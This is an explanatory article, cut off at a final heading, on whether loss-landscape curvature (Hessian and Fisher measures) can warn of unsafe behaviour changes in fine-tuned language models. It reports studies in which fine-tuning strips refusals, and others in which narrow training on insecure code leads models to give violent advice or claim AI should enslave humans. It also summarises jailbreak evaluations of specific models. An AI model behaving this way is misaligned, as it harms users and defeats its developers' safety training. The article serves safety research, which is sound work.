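# Can loss landscape geometry warn of unsafe changes in a model's behaviour?

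## What is loss landscape geometry, and what would it have to warn of?

The loss landscape of a neural network is its error as a function of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of weights, so its landscape is a surface over billions of dimensions. The geometry of the landscape is the shape of that surface around a trained model: how steeply it rises, in which directions, and how far the weights can move before the error grows. Researchers have long measured this shape to study why training is stable or unstable and why some networks do better than others on new data, and have more recently begun to apply these measurements to safety.

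Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and otherwise behave decently. Later training can undo this, sometimes by accident, and people now mostly learn of the damage by testing the finished model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) hope that curvature measurements will help move the field "from reactive red-teaming to predictive diagnostics". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. Whether the measurements can help in this way depends on what they capture and what we require of a warning.

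### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model's full list of weights, θ, determines the probability π(y | x) that it gives answer y to prompt x. The loss on a dataset of prompts and desired answers is the average of −log π(y | x). It is zero when the model gives every desired answer with probability 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. A desired answer with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the average, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6.

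The gradient, g, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Training moves the weights a short distance against the gradient, recomputes it, and repeats. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller dataset, starting from a trained model. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small addition to each, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 addition has 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

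### What curvature adds to slope

Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights by a step Δ. If the step is small, the new loss is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The term gᵀΔ is slope times distance. The last term, the curvature term, corrects for the slope changing along the way. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its entries give the rate at which each slope changes as each weight moves. At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term remains.

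For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might have the loss ½(100a² + b²), which has its minimum at a = b = 0. The Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving a by 0.1 from there raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by 0.1 raises it by 0.005. b has to move ten times as far as a to raise the loss by the same amount. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, compare such a landscape to a valley with steep sides and a river along its floor.

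The damage a step does depends heavily on its direction. A step of length 1 down the river, along b, raises the loss by 0.5. Turning that step ten degrees towards the steep side raises the loss by about 2.0 instead, although the step's length and the landscape are unchanged. A warning based only on the steepness of the valley therefore misses the effect of the step's direction.

In a real model, the steep and flat directions are mixtures of many weights. They are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them, so ΔᵀHΔ is the sum over directions of the eigenvalue times the squared distance moved. A few eigenvalues are typically large and most are close to zero. Springer and colleagues calculate that if fine-tuning moved a model's n weights by a random step of length η, the expected rise in loss would be η²/2 times the average of all n curvatures. With billions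 of weights and few steep directions, that average is tiny, so random steps would almost never do harm. Fine-tuning often does harm, which Springer and colleagues take as evidence that its steps are far from random.

### Fisher information

The Hessian describes the loss. A related matrix, the Fisher information, describes the model's behaviour directly, by way of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each prompt, draw answers y from the model itself, take the gradient of log π(y | x), multiply that vector by its own transpose, and average over answers and prompts. The result is the Fisher information F, and for small steps

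KL(old model ‖ new model) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The divergence between a model and itself is zero, the lowest value it can take, so the surface has no slope at that point and only its curvature matters.

Springer and colleagues use this to relate the two matrices. If the model's answers match the ideal safe answers exactly, any rise in the loss on those answers equals the KL divergence, and the Hessian of that loss is the Fisher information. They call this assumption idealised. A deployed model that still answers some harmful requests does not meet it, so the gradient term must be included again.

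The formula is also local, which matters for a warning because low curvature at the starting point doesn't guarantee that behaviour will stay similar after a large change in the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w and refuses a harmful request with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it refuses 99% of the time, so the confident model looks very flat. If w then falls by 6, the chance of refusal drops from 99% to about 20%. The true KL divergence is about 1.55, but the second-order formula gives 0.18.

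### The kinds of sharpness

Sharpness summarises curvature in one number, but different papers use different numbers. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses the word only for the largest eigenvalue, either of the Hessian or of a version adjusted for the optimiser. This measure is popular because it governs whether training stays stable at a given step size. Others use the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) measures how much the loss rises, using both the worst rise over all changes to the weights within some radius and the average rise from adding Gaussian noise to the weights.

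The four agree closely on the two-weight example but differ in larger models. The table compares that example with a landscape that has the same steep direction and 10,000 directions of curvature 1. Both models are at their minimum.

| Measure | One steep, one flat direction | One steep, 10,000 flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 100 |
| Trace | 101 | 10,100 |
| Worst rise within radius 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
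| Average rise, noise of 0.1 per weight | 0.505 | 50.5 |

The two landscapes have the same largest eigenvalue, but the average rise in loss is a hundred times greater in one than in the other. For very small perturbations, the worst rise is half the Hessian's largest eigenvalue times the squared radius, and the average rise is half its trace times the noise variance. For larger perturbations, the measured rises can differ from these values. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, found that the size of the perturbation typically mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. They also scale each perturbation by the size of the weight it affects, because rescaling a network's layers can change the unscaled sharpness values without changing the network's function.

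Kalra and colleagues describe directional sharpness, the curvature along the step that training is about to take. Unlike the previous measures, it is specific to a particular fine-tuning run. For plain gradient descent, it is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how strongly the gradient points along each eigenvector, so it can never exceed the largest eigenvalue. In the two-weight example, the gradient at a = 0, b = 1 runs along the river, so the directional sharpness there is 1, although the largest eigenvalue is still 100.

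### One model, many landscapes

A loss needs a dataset, and so does every quantity built from it. There is no such thing as the curvature of a model, only its curvature on some set of prompts and answers. Two datasets matter for safety. The safety loss is the loss on harmful prompts paired with the desired safe answers, usually refusals. The fine-tuning loss is the loss on whatever the new training data contain. The step Δ comes from following the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, but the damage it does depends on the gradient and Hessian of the safety loss:

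change in safety loss ≈ g_safeᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_safeΔ

A paper that reports a sharp minimum of the fine-tuning loss has therefore measured something different from the fragility of the refusals.

The same weights can have different curvature on different data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated one model's curvature on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and separately on 100 science questions paired with correct answers. They used the empirical Fisher, a stand-in for the Fisher information that takes its gradients on the dataset's answers instead of answers drawn from the model. The steepest direction held 49% of the curvature they counted on the safety data and 27% on the science questions.

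Kalra and colleagues similarly found that the same training step can improve a model on one dataset and make it worse on another. They used relative critical sharpness, which measures the curvature of one loss while training lowers another, and tracked a model's original pre-training loss as it learned mathematics. Scores on a mathematics test improved when the weights left the region where the pre-training loss stays low, but scores on a broad test of knowledge were better when the weights stayed inside it.

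### Three changes to predict

#### Safety fragility

Later fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, even when the new data are harmless. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on extra refusals until it answered none of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a standard test set. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. Afterwards, a version trained on 256 extra refusals answered 85.7% of the harmful requests, and one trained on about 10,000 answered 59.6%. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the figures were 24.5% and 11.0%.

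These percentages are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by another language model. In the 85.7% case, the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also fell, from 66.5% to 52.5%. Guo and colleagues stress, correctly, that the model lost much less ability than safety, but 14 points is a large drop for 100 examples. Any measurement that rises whenever a model deteriorates would therefore look like a safety alarm in this experiment.

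The size of the effect also varies with the set-up. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 100 random Alpaca examples and scored its answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.11 to 1.76, far from a collapse in safety. Guo and colleagues used a different scoring scale, model and training settings, so we can't tell from the two results how much of the gap is real.

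Attack success rates that look alike need the same caution. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and the measurements are valid. One possible difference is the number of attempts each study allows. A request that gets through 5% of the time on a single try gets through at least once in 50 tries 92% of the time, so a study that counts the best of 50 will report a much higher rate for the same model than one that counts single tries.

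#### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also produce broad misbehaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give violent advice or assert that AI should enslave humans when asked unrelated questions. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

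Emergent misalignment is a different failure from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but showed no comparable misbehaviour elsewhere. A curvature measurement taken on refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment is usually scored from a model's answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers commonly discard answers with a coherence of 50 or less and count the rest as misaligned if their alignment is below 30. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define emergent misalignment more narrowly, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that is caused by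 fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and does not come from a loss of ability. They score eight behaviours separately, from deception to toxic language, and express each increase as a share of the largest increase possible.

Across the eight open models and thirteen datasets that Domingues and colleagues tested, the average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, but found that larger models strongly tended to be worse. The two results may be compatible, because the affected families in that paper had more than 200 billion parameters and the largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

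The result for Qwen3.8-27B was near zero, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that LoRA left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. If so, the model may have seemed robust because of the training step rather than the shape of its landscape.

#### Jailbreak susceptibility

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Under a common jailbreak, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested.

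CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows in more detail how such scoring works. The evaluators used 30 malicious hacking prompts, picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, and calculated the share of responses that model graders marked as fully compliant. They also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, complied with few of these requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

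The expansion doesn't directly help with jailbreaks, because a jailbreak changes the input and leaves the weights fixed. The formula above describes the effect of moving the weights, which happens in the other two failures. Curvature might still correlate with susceptibility to jailbreaks, but someone has to show that it does. CAISI also distinguishes changing the input from changing the weights. Its tests cover prompt attacks, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its refusals by other means, however well it resists those attacks.

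### What counts as a warning

A useful warning has to come before the failure, distinguish the models or runs that fail from those that do not, and provide information that checks using less compute do not. Many published findings about geometry and safety meet only one or two of these conditions.

Timing is the easiest part to get wrong. A predictor has to be available before the behaviour changes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give an example that does not use curvature. They recorded a model's internal activity on test prompts before fine-tuning, and used it to account for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions afterwards. This does give advance information, but they had to fit the relation to scores from already fine-tuned models, and it concerns which questions will go badly, not which training runs.

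A concurrent marker changes at the same time as the behaviour. It can be useful if it is easier to monitor than the behaviour, but it has to keep tracking the behaviour under new conditions. Earlier work had reported abrupt shifts in LoRA weights as a signature of emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained models on misaligned and aligned data and found that these shifts did not consistently accompany misbehaviour.

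Guo and colleagues compared the curvature on safety data before and after fine-tuning and traced the loss of refusals to the last layers. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model restored 97% of the original margin of refusal over compliance. This is good evidence about the mechanism, but the comparison can't give advance warning because it requires a model that has already failed.

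Some measures are hard to classify as early warnings. The overlap score of Springer and colleagues combines the Fisher information of the original model with the weight change from fine-tuning. They present it as a way to assess risk before anyone observes a safety failure, so in that sense it is early. But calculating it requires the finished weight change, and by then one could simply test the model with harmful prompts.

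That simple test is the main competitor, but there are others. Training loss requires no extra measurement, since every training run records it, and Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly rose as the loss fell. Checking behaviour at intermediate points in training also takes little extra work. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, stopping early avoids emergent misalignment in most cases and keeps over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping because, in the Qwen model they followed, skill at the task kept improving after misalignment began to appear. Either way, a geometric measurement has to improve on these checks.

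It also needs a fair set of cases. If 2 models in 12 become misaligned, an alarm that never goes off is still right about 10 of them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, which covered two model families and three levels of safety training, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples always raised the attack success rate to at least 59.6%, while LoRA always left it at 24.5% or less. Knowing which method the developer had used would therefore be enough to sort all twelve results correctly, without measuring curvature.

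## How is curvature measured in a model with billions of parameters?

Any curvature figure for a large language model is an estimate, because the full Hessian is too large to store. It has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would take up about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. The Fisher information matrix is the same size. The usual solution, as in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), is to calculate only the matrix's products with chosen vectors, without storing the matrix.

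### Hessian-vector products

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Two gradients, taken slightly to either side of the current weights, are enough to estimate it:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Each gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the data through the model, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to find its slope for each weight. One product uses two gradients, so it takes two forward and two backward passes. Software can also differentiate the gradient exactly, with a similar amount of computation.

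If the step size ε is too large, the estimate mixes the curvature at different points, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested several step sizes on Pythia-160M, a small open model. A few steep directions stood out clearly when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix. A badly chosen step size can therefore hide the steep directions that a safety measurement is meant to find.

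### The largest eigenvalue

Power iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the vector gradually turns toward the direction with the most curvature. In the earlier two-weight example, with curvatures of 100 and 1, a vector halfway between the axes gives a first estimate of 50.5 for the largest curvature. After one multiplication, the estimate is 99.99.

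Finding the direction of greatest curvature takes longer in large models, because the search starts from a random vector, which in 8 billion dimensions has only about one part in 90,000 of its length along that direction. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, sped this up by starting from the eigenvector found at the previous training step, since it changes slowly during training. They needed fewer than five Hessian-vector products per step in models with billions of parameters. This makes it practical to follow the top eigenvalue during fine-tuning, but a one-off measurement of a finished model has no earlier eigenvector to start from.

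Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which may be negative if the model is not at a minimum, so *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) uses the Lanczos algorithm instead. Lanczos combines successive Hessian-vector products into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the highest and lowest eigenvalues of the Hessian. With up to 100 Lanczos steps, about 500 training examples gave a stable estimate across five random subsets.

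Lanczos relies on vectors at right angles to one another, but rounding errors gradually disturb these angles and produce false duplicates of eigenvalues, known as ghost eigenvalues. Fully correcting the vectors requires storing all the earlier ones, each of which has one number for every weight in the model. For 100 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, that takes 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per number.

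### The trace

The trace of the Hessian H, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, can be estimated with random vectors. Each vector z has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculating zᵀHz takes one Hessian-vector product. The average value of zᵀHz is the trace, because the products of different entries of z average to 0 and the squares average to 1. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) included trace estimation in PyHessian, an open-source toolkit that later studies have built on.

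The number of probes needed depends on how the curvature is spread across directions. If the probe's entries are normally distributed, the standard deviation of a single estimate is the square root of twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In the two-weight example, the standard deviation is 141 and the true trace is 101, so one probe is useless. In the landscape with one steep direction and 10,000 flat ones, the standard deviation is 200 and the trace is 10,100, an error of 2%. Some researchers argue that the curvature relevant to safety is concentrated in a few directions. If so, estimating its trace takes more probes than most traces need.

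The trace of the Fisher information can be estimated without gradients, using only forward passes. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows that adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation r to the weights changes the model's predictions by an average KL divergence of about r²/2 times the trace. r has to be small because the next term in the approximation grows as r⁴.

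Random probes and Lanczos together approximate the distribution of all the eigenvalues, called the spectrum. The computation required is proportional to the number of probes times the number of Lanczos steps.

### Fisher matrices in blocks and projections

A Fisher matrix takes less work because it needs only one gradient per example. With N examples, its non-zero eigenvalues match those of an N by N table whose entries are the dot products of the gradients divided by N. For 100 examples, that table has 10,000 entries. The remaining difficulty is storing the 100 gradients, each of which has one entry per model parameter.

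One method is to measure curvature separately for each block of the model. Guo and colleagues treated each weight matrix in each layer as a block, estimated a curvature matrix for it, and used the largest eigenvalue as the block's sharpness. This is correct for a change confined to one block, but it leaves out interactions between blocks, and fine-tuning usually changes many blocks at once.

Granziol and Juarev tested how much interactions between layers affect the Hessian. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector covering all the layers, then repeated the calculation with the vector set to zero outside one layer. If layers did not interact, that layer's part of the result would stay the same. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with 28 layers, the average relative error between the two results was 0.94. Curvature spread evenly over all pairs of layers would give about 0.98, so the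 Hessian had almost no block structure. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model the error was 1.21, although it was much lower for the final layer.

The other method is random projection. Springer and colleagues multiplied each module's gradient by a matrix of random signs, which reduced it to 4,096 numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this shrinks the Fisher matrix from 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries to 16.8 million. The projection approximately preserves lengths and angles, with a typical error of 1/64, or 0.016, in the cosine of an angle. Two random directions in the original space have a cosine of only about 0.0002, so a gradient and a weight change can overlap more than chance would explain, but by less than the projection error.

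Projection noise also inflates any score that squares these overlaps. On average, it adds the Fisher trace times the squared length of the weight change, divided by 4,096. A large change can therefore score higher than a small one even if neither moves the weights along the steep directions.

### Costs and the largest models

The table gives the cost of each method in passes over the whole measurement dataset.

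| Quantity | Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | Power iteration or Lanczos, m steps | 2m | 2m |
| Trace of the Hessian | s random probes | 2s | 2s |
| Trace of the Fisher | s draws of weight noise | s + 1 | 0 |
| Whole spectrum | s probes, m Lanczos steps each | 2sm | 2sm |
| Block-wise or projected empirical Fisher | One gradient per example | 1 | 1 |

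A hundred steps of power iteration thus take about 200 times as many passes as an empirical Fisher on the same data, which helps explain why safety researchers favour the Fisher. Power iteration is still practical, though. Granziol and Juarev needed 9.4 seconds for one matrix-vector product on a 32-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs and a batch of 64 texts, so 100 steps would take about 16 minutes.

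Granziol and Juarev measured the curvature of the largest model so far, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. The previous largest was a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, measured in *HessFormer* (2025). Both results are rough. Granziol and Juarev took 10 Lanczos steps on 64-token passages of Wikipedia text, did not correct for ghost eigenvalues, and call their result only indicative. *HessFormer* was also limited to about 10 steps and did not repeat the measurement with other data or random vectors.

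The safety studies use smaller models, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Researchers have applied the local learning coefficient, a related measure of how tightly the data constrain the weights, to models of up to 9 billion parameters.

### Why the empirical Fisher can mislead

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample-based estimate of the true Fisher information. It uses answers from the training data rather than answers sampled from the model. The two converge at a minimum only if the model can reproduce the true distribution of answers and has seen enough data for its size. Large neural networks rarely meet the second condition.

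The empirical Fisher can also differ from the Fisher when a model performs well. On two simple classification problems where the model's assumptions were wrong, Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher gave a badly distorted picture of the curvature, even though the model was at least 85% accurate. The model was only 73% accurate on the problem where the two matrices matched. When they used each matrix to adjust training steps, the resulting directions were sometimes almost opposite.

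Estimating the true Fisher need not take much more compute than estimating the empirical one. Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling one answer from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate with the same number of gradients, though a language model also has to generate each full answer token by token. Using the most likely answer instead of a sampled one biases the estimate. Even so, Springer and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both base their theory on the true Fisher but measure the empirical one in their experiments.

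### A steep spectrum from a small sample

Each gradient contributes one direction to the Fisher matrix, so 100 gradients give a matrix of rank 100 at most. The matrix for a block of 16.8 million weights then has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the model. Even after projection to 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,996 eigenvalues are zero. A sharp drop in the eigenvalues is therefore evidence that safety occupies few directions only if the drop is sharper than on a control dataset of the same size.

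The choice of control also matters because anything that makes the gradients more similar raises the top eigenvalue's share of the total. If the 100 gradients have equal length and every pair has a cosine of c, that share is (1 + 99c)/100, which is 1% when c is 0 and about 50% when c is 0.5. Refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases, which could make their gradients similar for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

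Springer and colleagues plotted the spectrum only for safe answers. Guo and colleagues did include a control, but in this simple model, average cosines of about 0.48 for refusals and 0.26 for science questions would be enough to produce the shares they found, 49% and 27%. A stricter control would pair harmless prompts with answers as formulaic as the refusals.

### A low value from a good fit

The empirical Fisher also shrinks as the model learns its targets. Kunstner and colleagues show that it goes to zero when a model fits the data perfectly, while the Hessian generally does not. The one-weight model from the previous section, which refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), shows how this shrinkage can look like robustness. With refusal as the target, the slope of log p is 1 − p, so the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)². The true Fisher is p(1 − p), which in this model is also the exact second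 derivative of the loss.

| Chance of refusal | Loss | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Fall in w that cuts refusals to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.9 |

Between 90% and 99%, the empirical Fisher falls by a factor of 100 and the true Fisher by a factor of about 9, but the distance to failure only doubles. Most of the apparent flattening comes from the lower loss.

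Guo and colleagues report that safety training lowered the top eigenvalues by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. They measured this on prompts and refusals from the dataset they had trained on, so a better fit to those refusals could by itself produce a drop of that size. Measuring on unseen prompts and comparing models at similar loss would help to show whether the drop reflects anything more than that better fit. Switching to the true Fisher would help only partly, since it also shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

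### What to report with a curvature figure

Because of these effects, a reader needs at least five details to interpret a curvature figure:

- The dataset, including whether the model trained on it.
- The targets: whether they came from the dataset or from the model, and the model's loss on them.
- The blocks: which weights the measurement covers, and whether the figure is a maximum, a sum or an average over them.
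- The sample size, which limits the rank, along with the number of probes, steps or projected dimensions.
- The seeds, meaning the random choices that the researchers varied, and the spread across them.

Guo and colleagues averaged their changes in sharpness over five estimation seeds, which shows how noisy the measurement is. But a warning has to be reliable despite variation between training runs, and they ran the fine-tuning with only two seeds.

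## Does rescaling the weights make sharpness meaningless?

Two models that answer every prompt identically can differ greatly in sharpness, even when curvature is measured perfectly. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue that flatness, as usually defined, can't explain why some networks do well on new data. Their argument is also a problem for curvature-based safety alarms, though more for some failures than for others.

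### One function, many curvatures

Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. At any such pair, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are w₁² + w₂² and 0. The top eigenvalue is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

Dinh and colleagues show that the same thing happens in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so one can multiply a layer's weights by a positive number α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the function. This divides the curvature within the first layer by α² and multiplies the curvature within the second by α². Unless the Hessian is zero, some choice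 of α makes its top eigenvalue as large as one likes.

Other definitions of sharpness fare no better:

- The worst rise in loss within a fixed radius becomes large if one layer shrinks until it lies within that radius of zero, because the neighbourhood then includes a network that ignores its input.
- In a deep network, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so it doesn't help to look beyond the largest.
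- The volume of the low-loss region around a minimum is infinite for every minimum, since one can slide along the equivalent weights forever.

In the two-weight example, rescaling can only make the model flatter up to a point. If w₁w₂ = 1, then w₁² + w₂² is at least 2, so no version is flatter than (1, 1). That minimum depends only on the function the model computes, while the curvature at a developer's actual weights also depends on how those weights are scaled.

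### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues' second point is more general. Sharpness can change even when the weights stay the same and only the coordinates used to describe them change. Writing a weight w as a function of a new coordinate u multiplies the curvature at a minimum by (dw/du)². Suppose a one-weight loss has two minima, with curvature 4 at w = 1 and curvature 1 at w = 8. Setting w = u³ puts them at u = 1 and u = 2, where the curvatures are 36 and 144, so the minimum that was sharper is now flatter than the other.

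Some common training methods change coordinates in this way. Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as a scale s times v/‖v‖, the direction of another vector v. Doubling v does not change the function but divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Every minimum therefore has equivalents that are as sharp or as flat as one likes in these coordinates.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish two kinds of reparameterisation. A symmetry, such as the rescaling of ReLU layers, moves the model to a different point in the same weight space, while a change of coordinates describes the same point with different numbers. A sharpness measure that is unaffected by one may still change under the other.

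### Measures that allow for rescaling

#### Adaptive sharpness

Adaptive sharpness measures each weight's change relative to the weight's own size:

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

The division is entry by entry. If a rescaling multiplies a weight by 10, the permitted change in that weight also grows tenfold, so the neighbourhood contains the same functions as before. For a small ρ at a minimum, the resulting sharpness is ρ²/2 times the top eigenvalue of an adjusted Hessian, in which each entry Hᵢⱼ is multiplied by |wᵢwⱼ|. In the two-weight example, every adjusted entry is 1, so the eigenvalue is 2 at both points.

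According to *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, adaptive sharpness is unaffected by the main scalings in a transformer, including those between the query and key matrices of an attention layer and between the two linear layers of a feed-forward block. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the feed-forward scaling only approximately preserves the network's output. About 20 gradient steps are usually enough to find the weight change that raises the loss most.

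Attention layers also have a larger symmetry. How much an attention head draws on each word depends on its query matrix Q and key matrix K only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with QA⁻¹ and K with KAᵀ leaves this product unchanged. A can rotate and mix the columns as well as rescale them, and adaptive sharpness doesn't account for the rotation and mixing.

Correcting curvature for scale can make it sensitive to rotation. Let q and k be vectors with two entries each, with the loss ½(q·k − 1)². If both are (1, 0), the adaptive curvature is 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and leaves their dot product unchanged, but the adaptive curvature drops to 1. The ordinary top eigenvalue is 2 in both cases.

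#### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, weight the curvature of a single layer by the size of its weights:

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ Tr(Hₛₜ), summed over all pairs of rows s and t

Here wₛ is a row of the layer's weight matrix and Hₛₜ is the part of the Hessian for rows s and t. When the weights grow, the dot products rise and the curvatures fall by the same factor. If w₂ is the chosen layer, κ is w₂² × w₁² = 1 at both points in the example.

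Petzka and colleagues prove that scaling whole layers leaves κ unchanged. Scaling individual neurons also leaves it unchanged, unless those neurons feed the chosen layer. To handle that case, the researchers first standardise the neurons by their variance across the data. Any invertible mixing of the chosen layer's outputs also leaves κ unchanged, which helps with an attention layer's value matrix. Mixing the layer's inputs leaves κ unchanged only in special cases, such as a rotation.

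Random probes can estimate κ much as they estimate an ordinary trace, using one Hessian-vector product per probe. The main drawback for safety is that someone has to choose the layer. There is also little experience with κ on transformers. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) extends κ to the convolutional layers of image networks and describes earlier tests as largely limited to fully connected networks.

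#### Fisher-based measures

The Fisher–Rao norm is θᵀFθ, where θ is the full list of weights and F is the Fisher information. Increasing every weight by the same small fraction ε changes the model's behaviour by a KL divergence of about ½ε²θᵀFθ. If the two-weight model's output is normally distributed with mean w₁w₂ and variance 1, the norm is 4 at both points. Linear symmetries, including the mixing of queries and keys, do not change the norm. Computing it also takes little compute, because it requires only the dot product of θ with each example's gradient. But it measures sensitivity in only one direction, in which all the weights grow in proportion, and there is no particular reason to expect fine-tuning to move the weights in that direction.

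Kristiadi and colleagues propose a more general correction, which replaces the Hessian H with G⁻¹H. Here G is a metric, a matrix that defines the length of a small step. If G changes with the coordinates according to the standard rules, the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H stay the same. However, almost any G gives this invariance, so invariance alone doesn't identify the right measure. For example, setting G to the identity matrix in the current coordinates just makes those coordinates the reference for measuring sharpness.

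The Fisher information, F, seems a more natural choice for G, but it has no inverse in a network with redundant weights. Researchers usually deal with this by adding a small constant to its diagonal, which again makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates. Even where F has an inverse, the eigenvalues of F⁻¹H may not distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. In the idealised case where H, the Hessian of the safety loss, equals F, every eigenvalue is 1 for both models.

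#### Removing the symmetries

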